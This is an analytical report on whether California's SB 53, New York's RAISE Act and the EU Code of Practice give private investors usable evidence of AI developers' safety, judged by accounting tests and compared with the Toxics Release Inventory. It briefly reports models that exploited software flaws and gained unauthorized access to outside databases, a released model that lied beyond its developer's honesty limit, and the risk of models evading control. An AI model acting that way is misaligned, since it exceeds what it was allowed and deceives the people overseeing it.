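# Whether frontier AI transparency rules give investors usable evidence of safety

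## What the three regimes are and what they were written to do

Frontier AI transparency rules are laws and official codes that require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to disclose information on how they manage severe risks. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge, or escaping its developer's control. Developers used to publish such information by choice, in whatever form they liked, but California, New York and the European Union (EU) now require some of it. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The EU's binding law is the AI Act, and a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply.

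Under all three regimes, developers publish some information and send other information to a government body. Someone outside government who wants to judge a company's safety can use the published information and whatever else the company chooses to share.

Private investors, who hold or buy shares in companies whose stock does not trade on a public exchange, are in that position. In AI they include venture capital funds, sovereign wealth funds (which invest a state's money) and large technology companies, such as Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which invested in Anthropic. They decide whether to buy, at what price and on what terms, and later whether to put in more money, sell to another holder or press the directors for changes. Safety affects all these decisions because a serious failure can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to withdraw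 a product. Investors often have to choose between developers, too. A fund that has money for only one needs to know how that developer compares with its rivals, which it can't learn from a description of one company's good intentions.

### Which companies and risks the state laws cover

The two state laws share their main definitions. The California act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. New York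 State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, sets the same two thresholds.

The revenue threshold matters to investors because venture funds often buy into a laboratory before it earns much. A company could raise billions of dollars, train a model above the computing threshold and still have to publish only a short model report with its web address, a contact channel, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must publish a safety framework (its written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks) and summaries of its risk assessments only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. The affiliate rule narrows this gap a little, because a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large from the start.

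Another gap is that a developer must publish a model report only when it deploys a model, which in both laws means making the model available to third parties for use. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report, however capable it is.

The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

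Other AI harms have a longer record than these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, followed an international scientific assessment in sorting AI risks by the strength of the evidence. The evidence was clear for scams, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations, and unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. That growing evidence has increased a good deal since. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Still, a developer can comply fully with either state law and publish nothing on bias, privacy or copyright, any of which could cost its shareholders money.

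### When the state duties begin and who receives the filings

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (legislative record, CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), and its duties began on 1 January 2026. Developers send their confidential filings to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

New York took longer to settle its text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes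 the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers will file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers.

Although New York chose a financial regulator, nothing in the RAISE Act indicates that the state had investors in mind. The office's tasks are to receive and review safety filings, pass them to other agencies where it sees fit, write rules and report once a year to the governor and legislative leaders. As of early December 2026, no duty under the act has begun, so whatever investors have learned from the state laws so far comes from California's.

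The scope of SB 53 may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to act for any update to take effect.

### The EU's binding law and its voluntary Code

The EU regime consists of a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act applies to any company that provides a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed that a company can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing brings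 a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which matters most here, applies only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most advanced models. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. A young laboratory that is not subject to the heavier state duties may therefore still have European ones.

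The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, which Bommasani and colleagues count among frontier model developers, are also absent from the list. These are large gaps for an investor who wants to compare companies across the whole field, because a non-signatory has made none of the Code's specific promises about what it will write down, send to the regulator or publish.

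The duties took effect in stages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers had to comply at once for models released from 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Its AI Office receives the filings.

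### Which documents the public can see

The table sorts the main documents by who can read them. Its sources are the two state texts and, for the Code, the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu. "Regulator-only" means the document goes to a government body that does not publish it.

| Document | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions allowed | Public, with redactions allowed | Partly public: full text to the AI Office, a summary published where needed to reduce risk |
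| Model report | Public, with redactions allowed | Public, with redactions allowed | Partly public: full report to the AI Office, a summary published where needed to reduce risk |
| Incident report | Regulator-only | Regulator-only | Regulator-only |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Regulator-only | Regulator-only | No separate document |
| Ownership statement | None | Partly public: the state publishes a list of filers | None |

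The state laws let developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Each state will produce a yearly report with anonymized incident totals, California from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028. A summary of risks from internal use covers models that the developer's own staff use, including models that no customer has seen.

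The Code requires less public disclosure than the American laws. A large frontier developer in California must publish its framework whether or not publication would reduce any risk. Under the Code, a provider must publish a summary only if doing so is needed to reduce risk, and is exempt if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. However, the provider must give the AI Office the complete framework without redactions, which neither state law requires. An investor looking at a developer covered by both systems will probably learn more from its American publications, while the Commission learns more than either state. The public may see little from a European developer below the state thresholds.

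### Illinois and Congress

Illinois joined California and New York when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights one addition to the California and New York model, a yearly audit by an independent third party. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

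Proposals for frontier AI rules are before Congress, but it has not passed a statute. A federal law could change the state regimes considerably. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, so investors cannot be sure that the current state disclosures will last.

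### The purposes in the official texts

SB 53 grew out of the California report. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and the final version came out in June 2025. Under the approach the report calls "trust but verify," policymakers should rely on developers' knowledge of their own technology and make sure that someone independent can check the developers' claims.

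Much of the case rests on the history of the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed doubt. Energy companies modelled global warming with fair accuracy but told the public that such projections were speculative. In both industries, companies knew more about the danger than anyone outside them, and lawsuits followed. The 1998 tobacco settlement committed manufacturers to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

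A bill of that size clearly matters to investors, but Bommasani and colleagues do not include shareholders among the audiences for transparency. In their summary, they write that transparency allows better decisions by "consumers, the public, and future policymakers". They favour publication over confidential filing in many cases because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm. They also list uses that are specific to governments: checking AI products before buying them, designing policy, and deciding where to direct limited enforcement resources.

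The report's argument about competition comes closest to investors' interests. It predicts that if companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that falls behind will stand out and attract scrutiny, producing a "race to the top". It also predicts that developers with suspect practices will be the most exposed to lawsuits. Both effects would affect a company's value, and investors would add to the competitive pressure if they charged careless developers more for capital. But these are predictions about incentives, and they depend on verification as much as on disclosure.

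California's legislators followed the report more closely on disclosure than on verification. The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency. The matching sentence in the act's findings keeps the other two but omits third-party evaluations. Another finding closely copies the report in saying that transparency advances accountability, competition and public trust, but omits the phrase "as part of a trust-but-verify approach". An earlier draft of the bill, preserved by CalMatters, would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passage.

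The findings are fairly explicit about the intended readers. The California legislature declared that existing voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and that mandatory reporting would give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same phrase. Both legislatures describe a narrower readership for incident reports, which are meant to inform public authorities of risks to public safety. Ziosi likewise describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy and to empower government bodies to verify the industry's claims.

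The Code is aimed even more at informing regulators. Its Transparency chapter is meant to give information to the AI Office and to "downstream providers", the firms that build products on someone else's model, while keeping that information suitably confidential. The European Commission suggests that signatories gain trust from "other stakeholders", which could include investors, though the Commission does not name them.

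None of these statements of purpose mentions investors, and where the state laws address ownership, they do so for other reasons. New York's ownership statement requires a privately held large developer to identify to the state everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the past five years. This includes venture funds with stakes that large. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the act doesn't make clear whether the list will include the owners' names.

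Both state laws also provide that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. An incident that cut a developer's valuation by $10 billion but caused no other harm would not meet the $1 billion test for a catastrophic risk. Securities lawyers call information "material" if a reasonable investor would weigh it, but in the definition of catastrophic risk the word describes a danger of mass injury or destruction. A risk could easily be material in one sense and not in the other.

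Investors can read what the public can read, and the documents can be useful to them even if legislators did not have investors in mind. The findings call for "standardized" and "objective" information, which is close to what an analyst comparing companies would want. The laws' purposes matter more when interests conflict. An official deciding whether to keep an incident report confidential has statutory reasons to consider public safety and trade secrets, but not a pending share sale. In New York, the new office may add publication requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency", so investors who want more disclosure there would have to argue for it on those grounds.

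## What makes information usable by an investor

Company accounts pose much the same problem as safety documents because the company writes them and outsiders must decide how far to rely on them. Two boards set most accounting rules, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in the United States and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards many other countries use. Each has a conceptual framework, which states the principles behind its rules. The boards developed the chapter on useful information together, and the IASB's version, summarized by the accounting website IAS Plus (2018), lists the same qualities as FASB's.

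Four of those qualities are good tests of safety information: relevance, comparability, verifiability and timeliness. Access is a necessary fifth test, because financial accounts are meant for investors, while some safety filings go only to a government office.

### The five tests

Information passes the test of access if an investor can get it before deciding. Publication alone may not be enough. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure systems in *The Political Economy of Transparency* and concluded that such systems generally work only when information arrives at a time, in a place and in a format that suit people's decisions. Restaurants in Los Angeles must post their hygiene grade in the window, where customers see it as they choose where to eat, and revenue rose at restaurants with high grades. State schemes for disclosing medical errors did much worse, partly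 because some key records stayed scattered across county courthouses. Unlike diners and patients, private investors can ask the company for documents before they buy, though a fund leading a large investment may get more than a small shareholder.

FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) defines relevant information as "capable of making a difference in the decisions made by users". Such information can help users predict what will happen or show them that an earlier prediction was wrong. FASB distinguishes relevance from materiality, which depends on the company and the size of the item. The failure rate of a model's safeguards is relevant, but a change from 1.0% to 1.1% may be immaterial at a particular company.

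Information is comparable, in FASB's sense, if it helps readers see how two or more things are alike and how they differ. A single company's report can't pass this test by itself. Using the same method at every company helps, but FASB warns that uniformity is not the same as comparability, because "like things must look alike and different things must look different". If two developers call a model "high risk" but set the threshold at very different levels of capability, investors can't see that difference from the label.

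Information is verifiable if "different knowledgeable and independent observers could reach consensus" that it describes its subject faithfully. An auditor can verify information directly, for example by counting cash, or indirectly, by checking the inputs to a calculation and repeating it. Verifying an AI safety test indirectly would mean asking the same version of the model the same questions and grading the answers in the same way. Promises are harder to check. The Financial Accounting Standards Board accepts that some statements about the future may not be verifiable until later, if at all, and advises companies to disclose the assumptions and methods behind them.

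Timely information reaches people "in time to be capable of influencing their decisions". Information usually loses value with age, although old figures can still show a trend.

A document can do well on most of these tests and still be of little use. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Test | The investor's question | Information that fails mainly on this test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can I get it before I decide? | A detailed, current risk assessment that goes only to a state office |
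| Relevance | Could it change what I do? | An accurate list of the languages a model can write |
| Comparability | Does it mean the same at another company? | A result that outsiders can reproduce, from a test that no rival uses |
| Verifiability | Could an independent expert check it? | A failure rate in a standard format, from records that only the company can see |
| Timeliness | Will it reach me before I commit money? | An audited test result that comes out a month after the share sale closes |

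FASB calls relevance and faithful representation "fundamental". A faithful representation is complete, neutral and free from error. FASB calls comparability, verifiability and timeliness "enhancing", and these cannot make irrelevant or unfaithful information useful. An outside investor usually can't see whether a safety document is complete and neutral, so it matters a good deal whether someone independent could check it. Plain language matters less, because investors can hire an expert to explain a technical document.

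### What it is worth to tell two companies apart

Suppose an investor holds $100 million of shares in an AI developer, and a serious incident would wipe out 60% of their value. The yearly risk of such an incident is 5% at company A and 15% at company B. The expected loss in a year is the holding, times the share of it lost, times the probability:

- Company A: $100 million × 0.60 × 0.05 = $3 million
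- Company B: $100 million × 0.60 × 0.15 = $9 million

An investor who knows that one company is three times as risky as the other, but not which one, has to treat each as having a 10% risk, which makes the expected loss $6 million at either company. If a report doesn't help the investor distinguish A from B, it can affect decisions only by changing the risk estimate for both. For example, the investor might conclude from it that the whole industry is more dangerous than share prices reflect. Otherwise, both expected losses stay at $6 million.

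Most real reports would fall between useless and perfect. If a report leads the investor to the safer company with probability *q*, the expected loss in millions of dollars is 3*q* + 9(1 − *q*), or 9 − 6*q*. A report that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss and leaves the expected loss at $6 million. The expected loss falls to $4.5 million at 75% and $3 million at 100%, so a report can save this investor at most $3 million a year. If the riskier company writes the more reassuring documents, *q* falls below one half and the investor would do better not to read them.

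Safety is only one consideration in the choice. If B's business were likely to earn the investor $4 million a year more than A's, an investor who could not tell their risks apart would choose B, while an informed investor would choose A. If B's advantage were $8 million, both would choose B, although the informed investor would have a reason to bargain over the price.

### Process evidence and performance evidence

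Safety information can be process evidence, which describes what a company says it does to manage risk, or performance evidence, which describes how its models and safeguards behaved. For example, a commitment to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon is process evidence, while a finding that a released model gave dangerous help in 12 of 1,000 such tests is performance evidence.

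A company's reported processes can look sound even when its safety record is troubling. *Shareholders and the environment* (Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens, 2021) describes the collapse of a dam at Brumadinho in Brazil in January 2019, which killed more than 250 people. Vale, the mining company that ran the dam, had reported full compliance with an international reporting standard in 2017. After the collapse, its president said the company was "100% within all the standards". An investor who read only about Vale's processes would have found little to worry about, but a dam at another mine, which Vale owned jointly with BHP, had failed about three years earlier and killed 19 people.

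Performance evidence is weak when the events are rare. Suppose the investor doesn't know which company is A and which is B, and one of them goes a year without a serious incident. The chance of this was 95% at A and 85% at B, so the probability that this company is A rises only from 50% to about 53%. After five clean years it is still only about 64%. A developer with no disasters may have been lucky rather than careful, and a young company has only a short record to examine.

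Test failures, near misses and smaller incidents happen more often than major accidents, so they can help investors distinguish safer companies from less safe ones sooner, provided that they are related to the larger danger. Where even these are scarce, evidence that a company follows its safety commitments is useful. This evidence deserves more weight when a commitment is specific enough for a breach to be obvious, and when someone outside the company checks whether staff kept to it.

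### A test case: the Toxics Release Inventory

Legislators chose the contents of the AI disclosures for officials and the public, so one could conclude that the disclosures cannot serve investors. An American pollution law can be used to test that claim.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. According to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), Congress meant to inform neighbours, consumers and environmental activists. The purpose clause in the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* mentions governments, researchers and the public, "including citizens of communities surrounding covered facilities", but not investors. US securities rules, by contrast, base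 disclosure on what matters to a company's value.

The first figures came out in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined what happened to the share prices of the companies that had reported. The sample, as Capelle-Blancard and colleagues describe it, consisted of 436 companies on two American stock exchanges. Hamilton used an event study, a method that estimates how a share would have moved on an ordinary day and compares that with how it did move. In the usual version, the "abnormal return" on a share is

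abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α and β come from the share's behaviour before the event. On the day of publication the abnormal return averaged −0.284%, a loss of $4.1 million in stock value for the average company. On a $100 million holding, a fall of that size would cost $284,000.

If the result holds, investors used information that Congress had gathered for other people. But an average fall in prices doesn't show that investors could tell one company from another. Prices would also have fallen if investors had learned only that manufacturers as a group polluted more than expected, which is equivalent to raising the expected loss at both A and B.

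Later studies compared companies more closely. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on publication later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. This fits the idea that investors had picked out particular polluters, although the heaviest polluters may also have had the most room to cut. *Toxics Release Information* (Khanna, 1998) followed chemical companies through several years of disclosures and attributed significant one-day share-price losses to investors' growing ability to compare companies as the disclosures were repeated.

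#### A flaw in the early studies

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, raised a more basic objection. The government published every company's figures on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved many of the shares together. The 1990 release, for example, came on the day that the oil producers' group OPEC announced a price increase, and oil shares rose. The early studies calculated their margins of error as if each company's abnormal return were independent of the rest. With 50 equally volatile shares, a correlation of only 0.1 between each pair makes the true margin of error on the average about 2.4 times the calculated one.

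Bui reran the analysis for oil companies. With the usual method, companies in the inventory lost about 0.7% on the first publication day. Bui then treated them as a single portfolio to account for the shared date, and looked at 50 trading days around the yearly releases. Returns differed significantly from zero on only four of those days, and were positive on two of the four. Companies with rising emissions did no worse than companies with falling ones.

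This weakens Hamilton's result but doesn't overturn it, because Bui corrected the figures for one industry and Hamilton's sample covered many. Reactions may well differ between industries, as they did among the three heavily polluting ones compared in *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013). Price effects in this field also tend to be small. In more than 100 event studies that Capelle-Blancard and colleagues reviewed, the median response to environmentally harmful events was a 0.6% fall.

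It is also unclear whether the inventory's intended readers used it more than investors did. Earlier work by Bui and Mayer, which Bui cites, found that the reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, but Sanders found that additional inventory data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. A law's stated audience is a poor guide to who will use the data. The evidence shows that disclosures written for others can serve investors, but not that they reliably do.

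#### Named firms, standard units and regular dates

Three features made the inventory usable by investors. The law requires each form to name the facility, so an analyst can trace emissions to an owner, though Bui had to telephone companies to establish who owned some of the refineries. The law also requires "common units", so in practice readers can add up pounds of chemicals and compare the totals. The forms are due every year on 1 July, so readers can see whether a company is improving. Anonymized totals, such as those California and New York will publish for AI incidents, do not name the developers, so they cannot help anyone choose between them.

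The inventory did less well on the other tests. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, but the early data included no index of toxicity. Factories may submit estimates, and the law does not require them to install new monitoring equipment. A senior official must certify each form, but Bui calls the data "basically unverifiable by the public". The figures also reached the public about 18 months after the year they described.

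Hamilton's study used the first year's data, which were widely regarded as unreliable, so investors may have reacted to wrong numbers. A price movement can show that people used a disclosure, but not that they drew the right conclusion from it.

### Private shares have no daily price

The comparison with AI developers is limited because event studies need daily share prices. Shares in a private company change hands in funding rounds and negotiated sales, often months apart. If a laboratory published a poor safety result in March and raised money in September, the new price would also reflect six months of revenue, product launches and news about rivals. Researchers could not isolate the effect of the safety result, as Hamilton tried to do. The share prices of large listed backers such as Microsoft are little help because they depend mostly on the backers' other businesses.

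Investors in a private company have to interpret safety information themselves, because there is no public share price that moves as other people read the information and trade on it. They may also have no buyer if the news is bad, whereas owners of listed shares can sell the next morning. A disclosure is therefore timely for private-company investors only if it arrives before the funding round or sale closes.

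The inventory also measured, in pounds, something that factories do every day. A developer's test results are at best an indirect measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it is harder to agree on a standard unit.

Companies without a daily share price can still feel pressure to improve. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of sites in the inventory and found that privately owned ones were among the faster to improve. Bui thought the pressure most likely came through government, since refineries had significantly lower toxic emissions for their size in states that set numerical targets for reducing them.

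## What published safety frameworks tell an investor

The safety framework is the broadest document that the three regimes make public. It describes how a company handles severe risk across all its frontier models, so an investor can read it before a particular model exists. It is evidence of a company's process, and its value depends on what the rules require it to include.

### Ten topics under the state laws

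SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. According to the text archived by AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
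3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a changed model needs a new model report
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
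8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each listed topic, but the developer decides what to say. For the second item, the developer picks the dangerous capabilities, sets the thresholds and chooses the tests. The act does not require any particular standard or a minimum amount of outside testing. Its definition of catastrophic risk specifies the size of the harm, but not how likely it must be before the developer has to act. One developer could accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100, and neither would have to publish the figure.

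Legislators largely wrote existing practice into law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, dates the first voluntary frameworks to September 2023 and counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding state bills failed, and that those that became law were more modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

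New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework, so a company can probably write one document for both states. However, New York's new office could use its rule-making power to ask for something more specific.

A large developer in California must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It doesn't have to publish the review, so a reader can't distinguish a careful review that found nothing to change from a cursory one. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define a material modification, so the developer first decides what counts as one. A company that relaxed its framework on 1 March could wait until 31 March to publish the change, so investors in a share sale that closed on 20 March might have seen only the old version.

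Developers that redact a framework must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investor with enough bargaining power could ask to read it under a confidentiality agreement.

### What the EU Code adds

The EU Code asks for more detail. Under its text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework with a high-level description of how they assess and reduce systemic risk. The framework must also contain several things that California does not ask for:

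- "measurable" risk tiers, defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
- an outline of the safeguards that the company would need at each tier
- an estimate, with reasons, of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far
- an account of whether and how outside bodies, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model

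The forecast would matter to an investor because reaching a new tier can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. The tiers are less useful for comparing companies because each company defines its own. The Code also requires only an "appropriate" safety margin and lets companies estimate risk in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

Signatories to the Code must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate or they are not following it. The assessment must record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". The Code does not require signatories to publish this record, although an investor would learn more from it than from most published frameworks, since it covers what the company did.

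Signatories must give the AI Office their framework within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summarised version, and only if and so far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so a company could publish very little. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026, the index recommended that Mistral, which had signed the whole Code, publish a full safety framework.

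### Binding frameworks and voluntary ones

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two frameworks, one required by law and one voluntary. An investor needs to know which one contains a given promise, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under the act and to justify any changes to it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, serves as both its California framework and the public summary of its European one. OpenAI describes it as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

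Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before SB 53's duties began. In a summary from that month, Anthropic said the framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI models, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, stays in force as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it.

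The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, objects to this arrangement. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, an outsider could perhaps dispute a model's tier, but could not show that Anthropic had failed to apply a safeguard it had promised for that tier.

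Anthropic wants flexible rules because fixed technical requirements may stop making sense as the technology changes. That is a fair reason to keep thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a company's own framework, which the company can revise at any time if it explains why.

### Which commitments an outsider could check

The table lists commitments from four companies and shows whether an outsider could later tell if the company had kept them. The first five come from OpenAI's legal framework. The next comes from Anthropic's voluntary policy, as described by Anthropic (2026). The xAI and Google commitments are as Gallagher reports them.

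| Company | Commitment | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Mostly, though OpenAI supplies the date of the change |
| OpenAI | Publish details of risk assessments when a model launches | Yes |
| OpenAI | Assess the framework at least every 12 months | Only with access to internal records |
| OpenAI | Hold back a model if its remaining risk is above acceptable levels | No, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
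| OpenAI | "May solicit" advice from outside experts | No, because OpenAI could ask nobody and still comply |
| Anthropic | Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Yes |
| xAI | Not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | Largely, if outsiders can run the same test |
| Google | Test again after an update with "meaningful new capabilities" or materially better performance | Partly, because Google decides what is meaningful |

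The easiest commitments to check concern paperwork and dates. They are useful to investors because a company that misses its own publication deadlines may be careless elsewhere. But the commitments most directly related to preventing a catastrophe, such as when to hold back a model, depend on the company's judgement.

OpenAI calls its tiers for cyberattacks "measurable thresholds" but defines them in words. A model is in Tier 2 if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Two experts could test the same model, get the same results and still disagree about whether the uplift was substantial. OpenAI sets levels of test performance in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but the framework doesn't include them. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality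 of available evidence".

That judgement can make OpenAI more or less cautious. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had, but could not rule it out. An investor might find that reassuring, but couldn't predict from the framework when OpenAI would do it again.

Numbers make a commitment easier to check if the company also defines what they apply to. The most precise commitment in the table is the limit on lying in xAI's August 2025 framework. But Gallagher reports that xAI soon released a coding model that exceeded the limit and argued that the limit didn't apply to it. A precise limit can also be lax, and a model that lied 49% of the time would meet this one.

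### What investors gain from publication

The first argument for frameworks is that they put promises on record. Companies could once drop a voluntary commitment without telling anyone. Anthropic argues that SB 53 prevents companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models become more capable or competition intensifies. The law also makes the promises in a published framework enforceable, unlike an ordinary statement of good intentions.

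Investors can see how a company's safety commitments change by comparing successive versions of its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and, according to Gallagher, dropped the core of that commitment. The rewrite added public safety roadmaps and reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was current by 8 July, so an investor who had read only the February text had missed several revisions.

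Dropping such a pledge could raise or lower a company's value. It removes a commercial risk, because a developer that had to pause might lose months of sales to its rivals. It also removes a safeguard against the kind of accident that could wipe out most of an investment. Investors may disagree about which effect is larger, but they can weigh the two only if they know about the change. The Future of Life Institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which suggests that investors should revise their risk estimates for much of the industry, not just for Anthropic.

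SB 53 did little to expose Anthropic's change, though. The pause commitment was in the voluntary policy, and Anthropic disclosed the rewrite under its own practice of logging revisions. The state's 30-day rule applies to material changes in the compliance framework. If companies keep their most demanding promises in a separate document, the rule may never cover the changes investors would most want to know about.

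The documents also show what a company has left out. In April 2025 OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the critical risks in its voluntary framework, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation again, probably because the EU Code lists it among the risks that signatories must address. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for manipulation, though it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The public text also omits the forecast the Code requires of when models will reach new tiers, and the safeguards required at each tier. The AI Office's copy may contain all of this.

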